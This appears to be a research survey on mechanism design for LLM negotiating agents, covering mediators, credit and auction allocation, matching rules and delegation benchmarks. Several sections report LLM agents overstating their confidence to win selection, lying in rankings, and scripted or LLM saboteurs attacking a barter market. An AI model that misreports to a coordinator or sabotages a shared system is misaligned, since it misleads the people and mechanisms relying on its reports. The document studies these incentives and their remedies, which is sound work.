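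Who profits from the mediation matters more. Myerson and Satterthwaite also consider a broker that controls all trade between the two sides and maximises its own profit. In the uniform example, the broker arranges a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. The expected gain from trade falls to 1/12, half of the maximum, and the broker keeps 1/24. An operator that earns a margin on each deal therefore has a reason to block some deals that would help both parties.

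### How far the limits bind LLM agents

Two companies' agents can easily meet the theorem's premises about private values, voluntary participation and subsidies. Negotiating over several things doesn't by itself remove the difficulty. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) examines the theorem for negotiations over several assets, with examples including patent portfolios and labour contracts.

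But the theorem does not imply that every dispute must waste value. If A and B both know that A cares most about the weekend and B cares least about it, they know a gain is possible, so the overlap premise does not hold. The premise also fails in the running example with a fallback of zero, where VCG payments leave a surplus.

According to *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, many researchers have shown that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. The paper also cites a result by McAfee that two traders can trade efficiently if the expected gains are large and a third agent with no private information can absorb any surplus or shortfall. A mediator could be that third agent, but only if somebody gives it a budget. Correlated information can also help, and the textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* points to work by McAfee and Reny on this case. For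 example, if a deadline affects both teams, the mediator can learn something about A's needs from B's report and use one report to check the other.

#### Repeated dealings

The theorem describes a single encounter. If A and B divide the cluster every week, a lie now may lose them the benefits of honest mediation later. Suppose that once either party catches the other lying, they split everything in half from then on. B's best lie gets it nearly 80 points this week instead of 62.9, a gain of at most 17.1. The equal split then gives B 12.9 points less than honest mediation would in every later week. B does better by staying honest if the chance of another week after each one is at least 57%. For A, whose best lie gains less, the threshold is 43%.

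This works only if the other side finds out about the lie. A report of 45, 32 and 23 may look reasonable, and the other side can't tell from the resulting deal that it was false. The record also has to follow the principal. If a company can replace a discredited agent with a new one that has no history, the threat won't deter lying. A mediator that remembers past reports also creates a new reason to lie, because a team that admits in week one that it can work around a lost weekend may lose the weekend every week after that.

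#### Verifiable claims

A mediator that can check agents' reports doesn't need to give agents an incentive to be honest. The mediator that Erdogan and colleagues tested came close to the maximum total gain when it had the agents' exact values. However, it was given those values, and getting true values is the hard part.

Some claims are easy to check. Usage logs show how often A's team runs jobs at the weekend, a signed quote supports B's claim that it can rent GPUs elsewhere, and a backup schedule proves a hard constraint. If a party could easily document a need and doesn't, the mediator can reasonably ignore it. Preference weights are harder to check, because logs may show that a team used 400 GPU hours but not how much it would have minded losing them.

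The mediator doesn't have to check every report. If an audit always reveals a lie and the liar loses its whole share, B risks losing nearly 80 points to gain 17.1, so auditing about 21% of its reports is enough to deter it from lying. For A, 13% is enough. If audits are sometimes wrong, such a severe penalty will also punish honest teams whose agents translated a vague instruction into the wrong numbers. Milder penalties require more audits. A mediator that can only make proposals also needs someone else to impose the penalty.

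#### Reading an agent's instructions

An LLM agent's private instructions are usually written text, which a mediator could read, unlike instructions in a human negotiator's head. If A's prompt contains the weights 50, 30 and 20, a mediator that reads the prompt doesn't need to ask A for them. Current standards don't offer this access. Albayaydh and Zhao note that in Google's Agent2Agent protocol, an agent never sees another agent's internal state, so inspection would need a separate channel and the principals' consent.

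It would also need to cover the principal. If A's team knows that the mediator will read the agent's prompt, the team can write the false weights 25, 45 and 30 there. The agent then honestly passes on a false report, and the team gains as much as before. Inspection is more useful when false instructions harm the team in other ways. For instance, if the same agent also schedules the team's jobs, false weights will make it schedule them badly. The mediator also needs proof that the agent actually runs on the prompt the mediator reads.

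A better solution is for the parties to decide whether to give the mediator access to their data before they know what the data will show. At that stage, neither knows whether it will later have something to hide. In Dai and Merotto's model, the need to elicit honest reports lowers the best joint result whenever sharing information could improve on no communication, but deciding early removes this loss. The model is about games such as price setting, not the division of resources, so its conclusions may not carry over exactly. But A and B could try the same approach by giving the mediator access to their job queues at the start of each quarter. They would have to do so before their needs became clear, with no right to withdraw afterwards, and the records would have to come from systems that neither team can secretly edit.

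#### Parties that do not optimise perfectly

All of these results assume that the parties find the lies that would benefit them. LLM agents may miss those lies, and they may also tell lies that don't benefit them. In an auction where honest bidding is optimal, one of the two Llama models that Albayaydh and Zhao tested bid its exact value in all 30 trials, and the other did so in only 1 of 30.

Some agents don't protect themselves against bad deals. Erdogan and colleagues report that when Claude Sonnet 5 agents haggled over a price without any information about the other side, they tried to accept an offer worse for them than no trade in 8.9% of negotiations. A mediator can get more agreements from such agents than the theorem allows, but only because some of the principals lose from those agreements.

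Principals have a reason to replace agents like these. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old, tended to make concessions. Programs designed to maximise their expected gain earned the most, although others often rejected their offers. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations between five frontier models. Opening aggressively, conceding in measured steps and waiting patiently were together associated with both the largest share of the gains and the most deals. Conceding quickly earned the least. When Bergemann and colleagues trained smaller models on examples of negotiation, the models' share of the gains roughly doubled, but they closed fewer deals.

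A mediator can therefore benefit from agents that happen to be honest, but it shouldn't depend on them. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that a company could change the incentives in all its negotiations just by upgrading the model behind its agent, with no signal to the other side. An operator that relies on a particular model's honesty has to retest whenever either party changes models, and may not know when that happens.

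## Dividing shared resources: how LLM agents report to a coordinator

Two teams that share a cluster every week may not want to negotiate each time, so they can let a coordinator divide it by applying a fixed rule to their agents' reports. After each round, each agent knows what share its report led to and can adjust its next one.

A report may state how many hours a team needs, how much it values them, or how confident an agent is that its work will be useful. The rule for dividing the resource may also depend on earlier outcomes. The arbitrator in Kumar and Yeoh's framework keeps a running total of each agent's gains and discourages agents that are already well off from taking more. If agents reported their own gains, they could misreport those too.

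### Bids and proportional shares

The *proportional rule*, or Kelly mechanism, divides a resource in proportion to the agents' bids. If the cluster has 100 GPU hours, and A bids 30 credits and B bids 10, A gets 75 hours and B gets 25. Each agent pays its bid, so both pay 0.4 credits per hour.

Without the payment, the agents would have no reason to stop exaggerating. B could claim 30 instead of 10 and get half the hours, and A could then claim 90 to get its 75 hours back. When agents have to pay for their bids, each stops raising its bid once the extra hours are no longer worth the extra credits.

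Suppose only the weekend is at stake, worth 50 points to A and 20 to B, and a credit is worth one point. In equilibrium, A bids 10.2 credits and B bids 4.1. A gets 71% of the weekend and B gets 29%, for a total value of 41.4 points, compared with 50 if A got the whole weekend. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* cites a proof that selfish bidding under this rule always achieves at least three quarters of the maximum total value.

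The researchers had copies of Gemini Pro play this game in separate sessions. When the prompt told the agents to maximise their gain in the current round only, they reached the equilibrium. With a different prompt, two agents learned to keep their bids low, which left both better off. The whole resource was worth 2 to an agent, so equilibrium bids of 0.5 left each agent with 0.5, while bids of 0.1 would leave each with 0.9.

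But this prompt already contained most of the answer. It included an explanation that everyone saves money if all bids fall by the same factor, advice to bid well below the equilibrium, and instructions to match low bids and punish high ones. Without this advice, an agent might have worked out that the best reply to a bid of 0.1 is about 0.35, which would leave it with 1.21. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether LLM agents would bid low on their own.

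Cooperation was also fragile. In larger groups, agents cooperated only when they could see each other's individual bids. Agents that saw only the total behaved erratically, even though they needed only the total to calculate their own payoffs. In a similar game about how much to produce, one agent began to defect just before the last round. When the agents' valuations were far apart, both played selfishly.

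Low bids can lead to a worse division. If A and B both bid one credit for the weekend, they save credits, but the coordinator can no longer tell from the bids who values the weekend more. They split the weekend evenly, which lowers the total value to 35 points.

### Credits in place of money

Teams inside a company may have no money to bid with. If they share a resource repeatedly, credits that can be spent only on that resource can work in a similar way, because a team that takes too much now can claim less later.

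Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, study a pool to which each agent contributes a fixed amount in every round. The agents, which are not LLMs, report how much they need, and their needs vary. In one example, three teams contribute one machine each. Each team needs six machines in total over three rounds, but Team 3 needs all six in the last round. The table compares a rule that treats each round separately with one that tracks credits.

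| Team | Need in each round | Machines without credits | Machines with credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 (total 4) | 1.5, 1.5, 0 (total 3) |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 (total 4) | 1.5, 1.5, 0 (total 3) |
| 3 | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 1 (total 1) | 0, 0, 3 (total 3) |

The credit rule, LendRecoup, gives a team one credit for each machine it lends and takes one away for each machine it borrows. In a shortage, a team's claim is its own contribution plus its credits. Team 3 lent one machine in each of the first two rounds, so it can claim three machines in the last.

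LendRecoup never leaves a machine idle while a team needs it. An honest team always does at least as well over time as it would with only its own machines. No team can get more out of the current round by misreporting, and a team that exaggerates may spend credits on machines it can't use.

A team that plans several rounds ahead can still gain by lying about its needs. Zahedi and Freeman describe a team that needs 1, 2, 0, 0 and 3 machines over five rounds and gets four in total if it is honest. If it claims to need nothing in the first round, another team borrows its machine and the lying team earns a credit. It loses one machine in the first round but gains half a machine in the second and a whole one in the fifth, which raises its total to 4.5.

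The team lies by hiding a need rather than exaggerating one, and to know that the lie will help, it has to predict every team's needs for all five rounds. No change to the rule would remove the problem completely. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule that treats all teams alike can be Pareto-efficient, give lenders this kind of priority and make honesty optimal over many rounds, all at once.

They also simulated 50 agents over 500 rounds, using demand records from a Google cluster. Under LendRecoup, no agent did worse than it would have with only its own machines. Under two other rules that favour agents with low past allocations, about 36% of agents did slightly worse.

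#### An auction with artificial money

Zahedi and Freeman assume that every machine a team needs is worth the same to it. But a team may need the whole cluster on two weekends and care much more about the one before a deadline. An auction lets it express that difference. *Online Resource Sharing* (Lin, Hall and colleagues, 2025) analyses repeated auctions of a resource that only one agent can use at a time, such as a computer cluster shared by several laboratories. Each agent starts with a budget of artificial money in proportion to its fair share. The highest bidder wins the round and pays its bid. The analysis is mathematical and does not involve LLMs.

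Suppose A and B are each entitled to half of the 52 weekends in a year, and each receives 26 tokens. A's *ideal utility* is the value it would get from the 26 weekends it values most. Lin and colleagues recommend that A bid only on those weekends, choosing a random amount between zero and about 2.41 tokens each time, until its tokens run out. Over many rounds, this guarantees A about 59% of its ideal utility, whatever B does.

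The bids have to be random. If A always bid the same amount, B would know how much it needed to bid to win, and A could not guarantee itself more than half of its ideal utility. No method of allocation can guarantee every agent more than about 63%. The worst case assumes that the others are trying to hurt A, but if A and B both follow the recommended strategy, each can expect about 75%.

The guarantee assumes that a weekend's value to A does not depend on the previous weekend or on B's needs. This assumption fails if a project makes four weekends in a row valuable. The guarantee is also weaker over a short series, and 52 rounds may not be enough to get close to 59%.

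The coordinator cannot learn from A's random bids how much a weekend is worth to A. The auction protects A's share without requiring honest reports from anyone. That may be enough to divide a cluster, but a mediator looking for a trade across several issues would learn little from such bids.

### When stated confidence decides

A coordinator may also give resources to the agents that seem most likely to use them well. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how LLM agents report their confidence when those reports determine which agents are chosen. Six agents (two copies each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) competed to supply documents for 200 web searches. For each search, the coordinator chose the two agents that reported the highest probability that their contribution was relevant.

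The researchers first recorded each agent's documents, evidence and initial confidence. They then asked the same model for its final confidence under three conditions. In the neutral one, nothing depended on the answer. In the second, the agent received a reward for getting a place. The third added a score for accuracy to this reward.

| Condition | Average change in confidence, compared with neutral | Share of eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
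|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0% |
| Reward for a place | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Reward for a place and accuracy score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The eligible agents are those whose initial confidence was too low for a place. If nearly all of them raise their reports above the old cutoff, a coordinator with only two places to give learns very little.

It is hard to say how much of this was lying. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, a model's initial confidence is only a stand-in for what it believes. An agent's second answer also differed from its first by 0.185 on average, even in the neutral condition. But random variation alone would not explain why confidence rose so much more when a place was at stake.

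#### Why a small lie still pays

The accuracy score in the experiment was the Brier score, 1 − (*r* − *y*)², where *r* is the reported probability and *y* is 1 if the contribution is relevant and 0 otherwise. If only this score matters to an agent, it does best by reporting what it believes. An agent that believes the probability is 0.6 has an expected score of 0.76 if it reports 0.6 and 0.75 if it reports 0.7. Overstating the probability by *d* lowers the expected score by *d*², or by η*d*² if the coordinator gives the score a weight of η.

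An agent either gets a place or doesn't. If a place brings a benefit of *b*, an agent that secures one by overstating its confidence by *d* is better off whenever *b* > η*d*². Suppose *b* is 0.1, η is 1, and the agent needs to report 0.7 instead of 0.6. It loses 0.01 by lying and gains 0.1 from the place. It would still be better off if it had to overstate its confidence by 0.3, because it would lose only 0.09.

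Even if the coordinator made the accuracy score 100 times as important, an agent within 0.03 of the cutoff would still gain by lying, because the penalty for such a small lie would be less than 0.1. A heavier penalty means fewer agents can gain by lying, but some agent may always be close enough to the cutoff to do so.

#### Audits and compensation

Zhou and colleagues propose a mechanism that changes the agents' payoffs in four ways:

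- It takes back the benefit of getting a place.
- It checks a random sample of contributions and pays the agents in that sample that got a place if their contributions are relevant.
- It charges each agent for the loss its presence causes the others, as VCG payments do.
- It adds the accuracy score for every agent in the sample, with or without a place.

If the coordinator checks only 30% of contributions, it divides the payments that depend on a check by 0.3, which keeps their average the same.

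Suppose two agents compete for one place. One believes its contribution has a 60% chance of being relevant, and the other reports 70%. If the less confident agent claims 80%, it gets the place and expects to earn 0.6 for relevance. But it loses 0.7 for displacing the other agent and another 0.04 in accuracy, so it ends up 0.14 worse off than if it had been honest.

Under these rules, reporting honestly is an agent's only best choice, whatever the others report. The proof assumes that agents care only about their average payoff in the current round and that the coordinator knows exactly how much a place is worth to each of them.

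In 2011, Boutilier proposed a simpler scheme that only takes back the benefit and adds the accuracy score. This also makes honesty optimal, but in the example the lie would reduce the agent's reward by 0.04 instead of 0.14. An agent's calculation errors are therefore more likely to change the result.

To test these schemes on LLM agents, the researchers gave each agent a calculator that listed the agent's expected payoff for every possible report. The calculator did not mark the best report, and the agent still chose which one to submit.

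| Scheme | Average distance from initial confidence | Crossed the cutoff | Same selection as with initial confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Simpler scheme | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited mechanism | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both schemes removed most of the exaggeration, and the simpler one reproduced the original selection more often. The audited mechanism did better in a separate test, where a program chose the reports and the researchers added random errors to its payoff estimates. In that test, the audited mechanism changed the selection in 11.2% of cases and the simpler scheme in 18.6%.

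The calculator may also have helped agents lie when lying benefited them. Under the accuracy score alone, 75.3% of eligible agents with a calculator crossed the cutoff, compared with 51.6% of those without one. The agents with calculators also saw their competitors' reports, so the two experiments differed in more than the calculator. Still, agents that can do such calculations unaided may well exaggerate more than those in the first experiment.

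Zhou and colleagues did not test either scheme on LLM agents without the calculator, so we don't know whether an agent that only reads the rules would recognise that honesty is in its interest.

Exaggeration can make the coordinator's decisions much worse. In another test, six specialist agents diagnosed 50 database faults and competed for two places. A program again chose the reports that benefited the agents most. The coordinator's choice succeeded in 62.7% of cases with the accuracy score alone and in 90.7% with the audited mechanism.

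These gains depend on the coordinator knowing what a place is worth. When its estimate was off by 5%, the share of selections that matched honest reports fell from 100% to 46.5% under the audited mechanism and to about 15% under the simpler scheme. If A and B work for different companies, a coordinator is unlikely to know their benefits this precisely, because a place may bring A's team benefits such as prestige or a new customer.

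Rare audits also make payments unpredictable. When the coordinator checked 10% of contributions, the variance of payments was 15 to 30 times as high as when it checked all of them, and more than half of the rounds had no audit. A cautious principal might refuse to take part even if the payments were fair on average. The mechanism also does not prevent agents from colluding, and Zhou and colleagues leave open who would fund the payments.

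### False rankings

Some coordinators ask agents to rank the options instead of stating probabilities or amounts. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested five rules for turning rankings into an allocation. In each market, five LLM agents acted for job seekers, students or parents and ranked five companies, high schools or nurseries, and each agent received one place. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. They all knew the rule and each other's true preferences, which makes lies that benefit an agent easier to find than in a dispute where preferences are private.

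Under the *Boston mechanism*, each agent first applies to the option it ranked first, and every acceptance is final. Suppose teams A, B and C each need one time slot on a cluster, and the slots are the weekend, the weekdays and the nights. A and C both want the weekend most, and C has priority for it. B wants the weekdays most. They are A's second choice, and A has priority over B for them. If A reports its preferences honestly, C gets the weekend, B gets the weekdays, and A is left with the nights. If A falsely ranks the weekdays first, it gets them.

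*Deferred acceptance* removes the need for this lie by making each acceptance provisional until the end. A can apply for the weekend slot, lose to C, and still take the weekday slot from B, so A is no worse off for asking for its favourite first.

| Rule | Is honesty always optimal? | How the LLM agents behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Random order: agents take turns choosing from what is left | Yes | Honest in 99% to 100% of cases |
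| Deferred acceptance | Yes | Mostly close to 100% honest |
| Top trading cycles: agents trade their priorities with each other | Yes | Less honest, with Gemini mostly between 70% and 90% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance: drops claims that block others without helping the claimant | No | Fairly honest, and lies often backfired |
| Boston mechanism | No | Least honest, and lies often paid |

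Under the Boston mechanism, the agents that lied often got an option they preferred to what they would have received if everyone had been honest. Others sometimes did worse as a result. Under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, few liars did better and many did worse, even in markets where a profitable lie existed. The agents may have misunderstood the complicated rule or overthought their strategy. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell which. (Their comparison is with a market where everyone is honest, so it does not isolate the effect of one agent's lie.)

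People lied more often than the LLM agents in comparable experiments. In the two markets where efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance rewards some lies, the agents were honest 87% of the time under that rule, compared with about 70% for people. Under ordinary deferred acceptance, the figures were 95% for the agents and about 55% for people.

The agents may have learned some of this honesty from textbooks. In their reasoning, they sometimes named the rule and said that honesty was the best strategy under it, although the prompt did neither. A company that invents its own rule for dividing GPU time can't count on agents already knowing how to respond to it. The agents were also slightly less honest when the prompt described a labour market than when it described schools or nurseries, even though the rules were the same.

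The fixed rules usually did better than unstructured negotiation. When agents chose in random order, they reached an efficient result in at least 99% of trials in every setting. When they negotiated freely in randomly assigned pairs, they did so in at most 46% of trials. They did better when they could choose whom to talk to, and with one set of preferences GPT-5.2 agents reached an efficient result in 84% to 93% of trials.

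A and B could use a version of the random-order rule. The coordinator tosses a coin, the winner chooses one of the three issues, and the other party gets the remaining two. If A wins, it takes the weekend, and the outcome is (50, 80). If B wins and takes the weekday time, the outcome is (70, 40). Neither can gain by choosing anything other than its favourite. On average each gets 60 points, 10 more than from an even split, although B gets only 40 if it wins the toss.

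### From these reports to a dispute

In these experiments, LLM agents misstated their confidence or their rankings, but not their bargaining positions. They often exaggerated when the benefit was obvious, such as when places went to the most confident agents or when the Boston mechanism assigned slots. Under more complicated rules, they lied in ways that hurt themselves. A party in a dispute may make the same mistake, especially if it doesn't know the other side's weights.

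The remedies are harder to transfer. A coordinator can eventually check whether a document was relevant and compare the result with the agent's stated confidence. It can't check preference weights this way, so an accuracy score would not work for them. Credits and artificial money suit repeated disputes better because they limit how much a team can claim, and nobody has to verify its preferences.

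None of these studies tests a setup in which LLM parties with known preference weights can lie to an LLM mediator that then proposes a compromise. Li and colleagues let agents mislead each other, but their setup had no mediator. The running example could serve as a first test. The experimenter would give A and B their weights, tell them that the mediator uses the equal-gain rule, and ask each for a private report. The reports would show whether either agent finds a lie that benefits it, and how often both lie and lose the trade.

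## Mediators that act for the agents

A party can gain by lying to a mediator only if the mediator uses what the parties tell it about themselves. A delegation mediator can work without that information, because it only needs to know which parties have let it choose their moves.

After an ordinary mediator has found a good trade, the parties still have to carry it out, and a mediator that acts for them helps with this. Suppose A and B start from the even split and have agreed on (57.5, 70). A has to release its half of the engineer's hours and a quarter of the weekday time, and B has to release its half of the weekend. Each agent controls its own bookings, and neither can see what the other has done until the week begins.

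| | B releases | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A releases | (57.5, 70) | (32.5, 80) |
| A keeps | (75, 40) | (50, 50) |

Each agent scores more by keeping its bookings, whatever the other does, so two selfish agents end up back at (50, 50), although both would prefer the trade. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

### Why delegating is never worse

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the usual version of the game, they get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

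Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, developed the theory of mediators that can play for anyone who asks. Under their rule for the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects for a player that delegates alone, as in the earlier case of standard and priority GPU requests. The table shows A's points in each case.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
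|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A defects | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| A delegates | 3 | 1 | 2 |

No choice in any column gives A more than delegating does, and if B delegates, both alternatives give A less.

The rule for a lone delegator is essential. If the mediator cooperated when only A delegated, B could defect and get 3, and A would have no reason to delegate.

Universal defection is still an equilibrium. If B defects, A gets 1 whether it defects or delegates, so it gains nothing by switching, and the same is true for B. This equilibrium is fragile, because A should delegate if it sees even a small chance that B will. It can be less fragile if delegating slightly reduces an agent's payoff. If the reduction is 0.1 points, A should delegate only if it thinks B is more than 10% likely to delegate.

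Tewolde and colleagues prove that the same construction works in any game that has a bad equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers. If everyone delegates, the mediator plays the better outcome. Otherwise, it plays the bad equilibrium for those who did delegate, so a player that stays out can get no more than it would in that equilibrium. The result requires every player to gain, so it does not cover the (50, 80) trade, which leaves A no better off than the even split.

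### A mediator that learns its rule

In larger games, nobody may know the best rule in advance. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator to find one. The players were neural networks that learned from rewards, not LLMs, and the mediator learned alongside them. Its reward was the total score of the players that delegated to it.

This was enough in the prisoner's dilemma, where players delegated about 96% of the time and the mediator cooperated in 98% of the cases where both delegated. In other games, a mediator that maximized only the total payoff discouraged players from delegating.

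One of these games has three players, who can each contribute a unit to a common pool. The pool doubles and is shared equally among all three. If all three contribute, each gains 1. If only two do, each of them gains 1/3 and the other player gains 4/3. A mediator that maximises the total for its delegators contributes as soon as two players have delegated, so the third player does best by staying out.

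The other problem appeared in a prisoner's dilemma where the second player could also sacrifice its whole payoff to give the first player 5 points. Cooperation gave a total of only 4, so the mediator chose this option whenever both players delegated. The second player learned not to delegate, and both ended up defecting.

Ivanov and colleagues therefore added two conditions. A player that delegates should expect at least as much as it would get by staying out, and a player that stays out should not profit from the others' cooperation. During training, the weight on each condition rose while the mediator violated it and fell when the mediator more than satisfied it.

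With three players and a common pool, the mediator should ideally contribute only 75% of the time when two players delegate. The third player then expects 0.75 × 4/3 = 1 from staying out, the same as it would get by joining. The trained mediator contributed 77% of the time. On a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everybody does, the players scored 0.01 without a mediator, 0.65 with one that only maximised the total, and 0.89 with one that also had the two conditions. With ten players, the score was 0.005 with the mediator that only maximised the total and 0.83 with the one that also had the conditions.

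In the game with the sacrifice, the improved mediator chose cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice about 40%. This gave the second player about 1.2 points on average, slightly more than the 1 it would get if both defected. Both players delegated at least 98% of the time. The average total was about 4.35 points, and no mediator could get more than 4.5 without the second player ceasing to delegate.

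How long a player hands over its moves also affects whether it delegates. In a game with two rounds, cooperation lost one player a point in the first round and gained it 2 points in the second. The player delegated in the first round only about 1% of the time when it could decide separately in each round, but 99% of the time when it had to decide once for both. A and B could delegate for a quarter instead of a week, so that the mediator can ask one team for a concession now and compensate it later. But a team whose needs change in the second week would still be bound by the arrangement.

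All of these games were simple enough for the researchers to work out the best outcome themselves. The experiments show that a mediator can learn to keep players willing to delegate, but not that it could find a good compromise in a complicated dispute.

### Six language models and four games

CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, was the first test of delegation mediators with LLM agents. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the much older GPT-4o, and a small open model, Qwen3-30B. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and gave the possible moves neutral names. The models played every possible match-up three times in four games:

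- The prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs given above.
- A public goods game, in which three players can contribute to a common pool that grows by half.
- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money and the other decides whether to share the returns.
- The traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers are equal, both score that number. If not, the player with the lower number scores 2 points more than that number, and the other scores 2 points less than it.

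The players designed the mediator themselves. Each proposed a rule for which move the mediator would make for one delegator, for two, and so on. The players then voted, approving as many proposals as they liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. Finally, each player decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator. The mediator was a lookup table, not an LLM. Its move depended only on how many players had delegated, and it made the same move for all the delegators.

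The researchers compared this with three other ways of supporting cooperation. Under *contracts*, players could agree on payments that depended on each player's move. Under *repetition*, they played the same opponent again and saw its recent moves. Under *reputation*, they played new opponents and saw how those opponents had behaved towards others. In the table, 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

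| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with the histories of past opponents too | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with the opponent's own history only | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected, whether or not it used reasoning. The last column comes from a calculation in which users gradually switch to the models that score best. This switching drives out the more cooperative models when there is no mechanism, but favours models that can cooperate when there is mediation, contracts or repetition.

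The average score for mediation reached 1.000 after selection because weak models had almost disappeared from the population. GPT-4o still hadn't learned to use mediation well and scored only 0.251 when it met the final population. A company can choose its own agent but usually not the other side's, so the 0.695 may be a better guide to what it should expect.

#### Contracts compared with mediation

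Contracts did better than mediation on average, but almost all of their lead came from the public goods game, where contracts scored 0.88 and mediation 0.47. The two were nearly equal in the prisoner's dilemma, and mediation was slightly ahead in the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues also report uncertainty in the overall averages (±0.037 for contracts and ±0.082 for mediation) that is large compared with the gap between them.

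One reason is that mediation depends on everyone delegating. If four of the six models reliably delegate, a random pair contains only reliable models 44% of the time, and a random group of three only 30% of the time. Contracts also need everyone's consent, but the models gave it more readily. Once a contract is in force, the choice of move is simple. For example, if a contract in the prisoner's dilemma makes a defector pay the other player 2 points, a player gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other does.

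But contracts require something the players can transfer, such as money or credits, and the payments can also leave one side worse off. Claude scored 0.863 with mediation and 0.557 with contracts. In the public goods game, it averaged less with contracts than it would have got if everyone had defected, although this result varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, a weakness that mostly disappeared once selection had made GPT-4o and Qwen rarer. For a principal worried about being exploited, mediation may be the better choice even if its average is lower.

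Two teams that share a cluster every week may not need mediation or contracts. Repetition requires no third party, and in the trust game it scored 0.89, higher than both. It did worse in the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game, where several models defected in the first round. Reputation was weaker still, and more information made it worse. The models cooperated less with opponents that had cooperated in the previous round than with opponents that had no history.

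#### The quality of the proposed mediators

In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, it was an equilibrium for every agent to delegate under 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators. The rate was about 22% lower in the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o's proposals often failed to produce this equilibrium in both of those games, Qwen's often failed in the traveller's dilemma, and GPT-5.2's often failed in the public goods game.

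A few badly designed proposals did little harm because the players could vote for a better one. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time, though mediators in the public goods game were an exception. Players could still choose not to delegate after the vote.

GPT-4o and Qwen often failed at that last step. GPT-4o's written reasoning may help explain its failures, since it sometimes recognised that delegating was the best move but still chose at random between its options to "stay unpredictable". Unpredictability helps in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit a pattern. Here, an opponent can't exploit a player that always delegates, because the mediator protects that player.

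Suppose B always delegates in the prisoner's dilemma, and A delegates 60% of the time, cooperates directly 20% of the time and defects 20% of the time. A averages 1.4 points instead of 2. B still averages 2, because it loses points when A defects but gains as many when A cooperates directly and the mediator defects for B. This probably explains why Claude averaged 2.08 points in this game with mediation, slightly more than the 2 from mutual cooperation, while GPT-4o averaged 1.31.

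In other games, one player's failure to delegate can hurt everyone. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes a game in which players reserve restaurants with limited space. A mediator can punish a player that has not delegated by sending all the others to the same restaurant, but many of them then miss out on a meal too. With agents as erratic as GPT-4o, a mediator should avoid threats that hurt the players that did delegate.

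### A market under attack

The players in CoopEval were selfish but not malicious. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested mediation in a market with saboteurs. Eighteen agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and benefited only from consuming the other two. They bartered with their neighbours and could take what they were offered without delivering anything in return.

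The agents again proposed mediators and voted on them, but decided for each trade whether to delegate. Depending on the winning design, the mediator could carry out the trade on the proposer's terms, split the difference if the quantities didn't match, or cancel it. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added up to 16 disruptive agents that followed fixed scripts. Mediation did best of the eight conditions they compared, which included contracts, reputation, fines and communication alone.

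Ng and Shen then replaced the scripted saboteurs with LLM agents, whose instructions they improved over six versions. The most effective attack lowered the honest agents' utility by 13.3%, and the market did not collapse. That is encouraging, but their definition of robustness only requires honest agents to keep a positive utility under attack, so a market could lose most of its value and still count as robust. The mediator was also part of the simulation software, so no attacker could bribe it, deceive it or stop it from delivering the goods.

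### What a delegation mediator needs

Whoever writes the rule has to know the payoffs well enough to say which outcome counts as cooperation. In CoopEval, every player saw all the payoffs. A mediator that holds A's and B's bookings can release them without knowing the agents' weights, but working out the (57.5, 70) trade required those weights. If the weights are private, a delegation mediator needs another procedure to find the trade first.

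The parties must also be certain that the mediator will follow its published rule, including the part that applies when only one party delegates. A short program is better for this than an LLM, which might interpret the rule differently when a party argues with the LLM.

Finally, the mediator needs binding power over the moves, so that A cannot delegate its bookings and then quietly cancel the release. Ivanov and colleagues point out that a player in their design cannot pretend to delegate and then act differently, because the mediator makes the move itself. They ensured this by running the mediator centrally, and they mention cryptography as an alternative. For A and B, the company would have to give the mediator control of the booking system, and both principals would have to authorise their agents to hand over that control.

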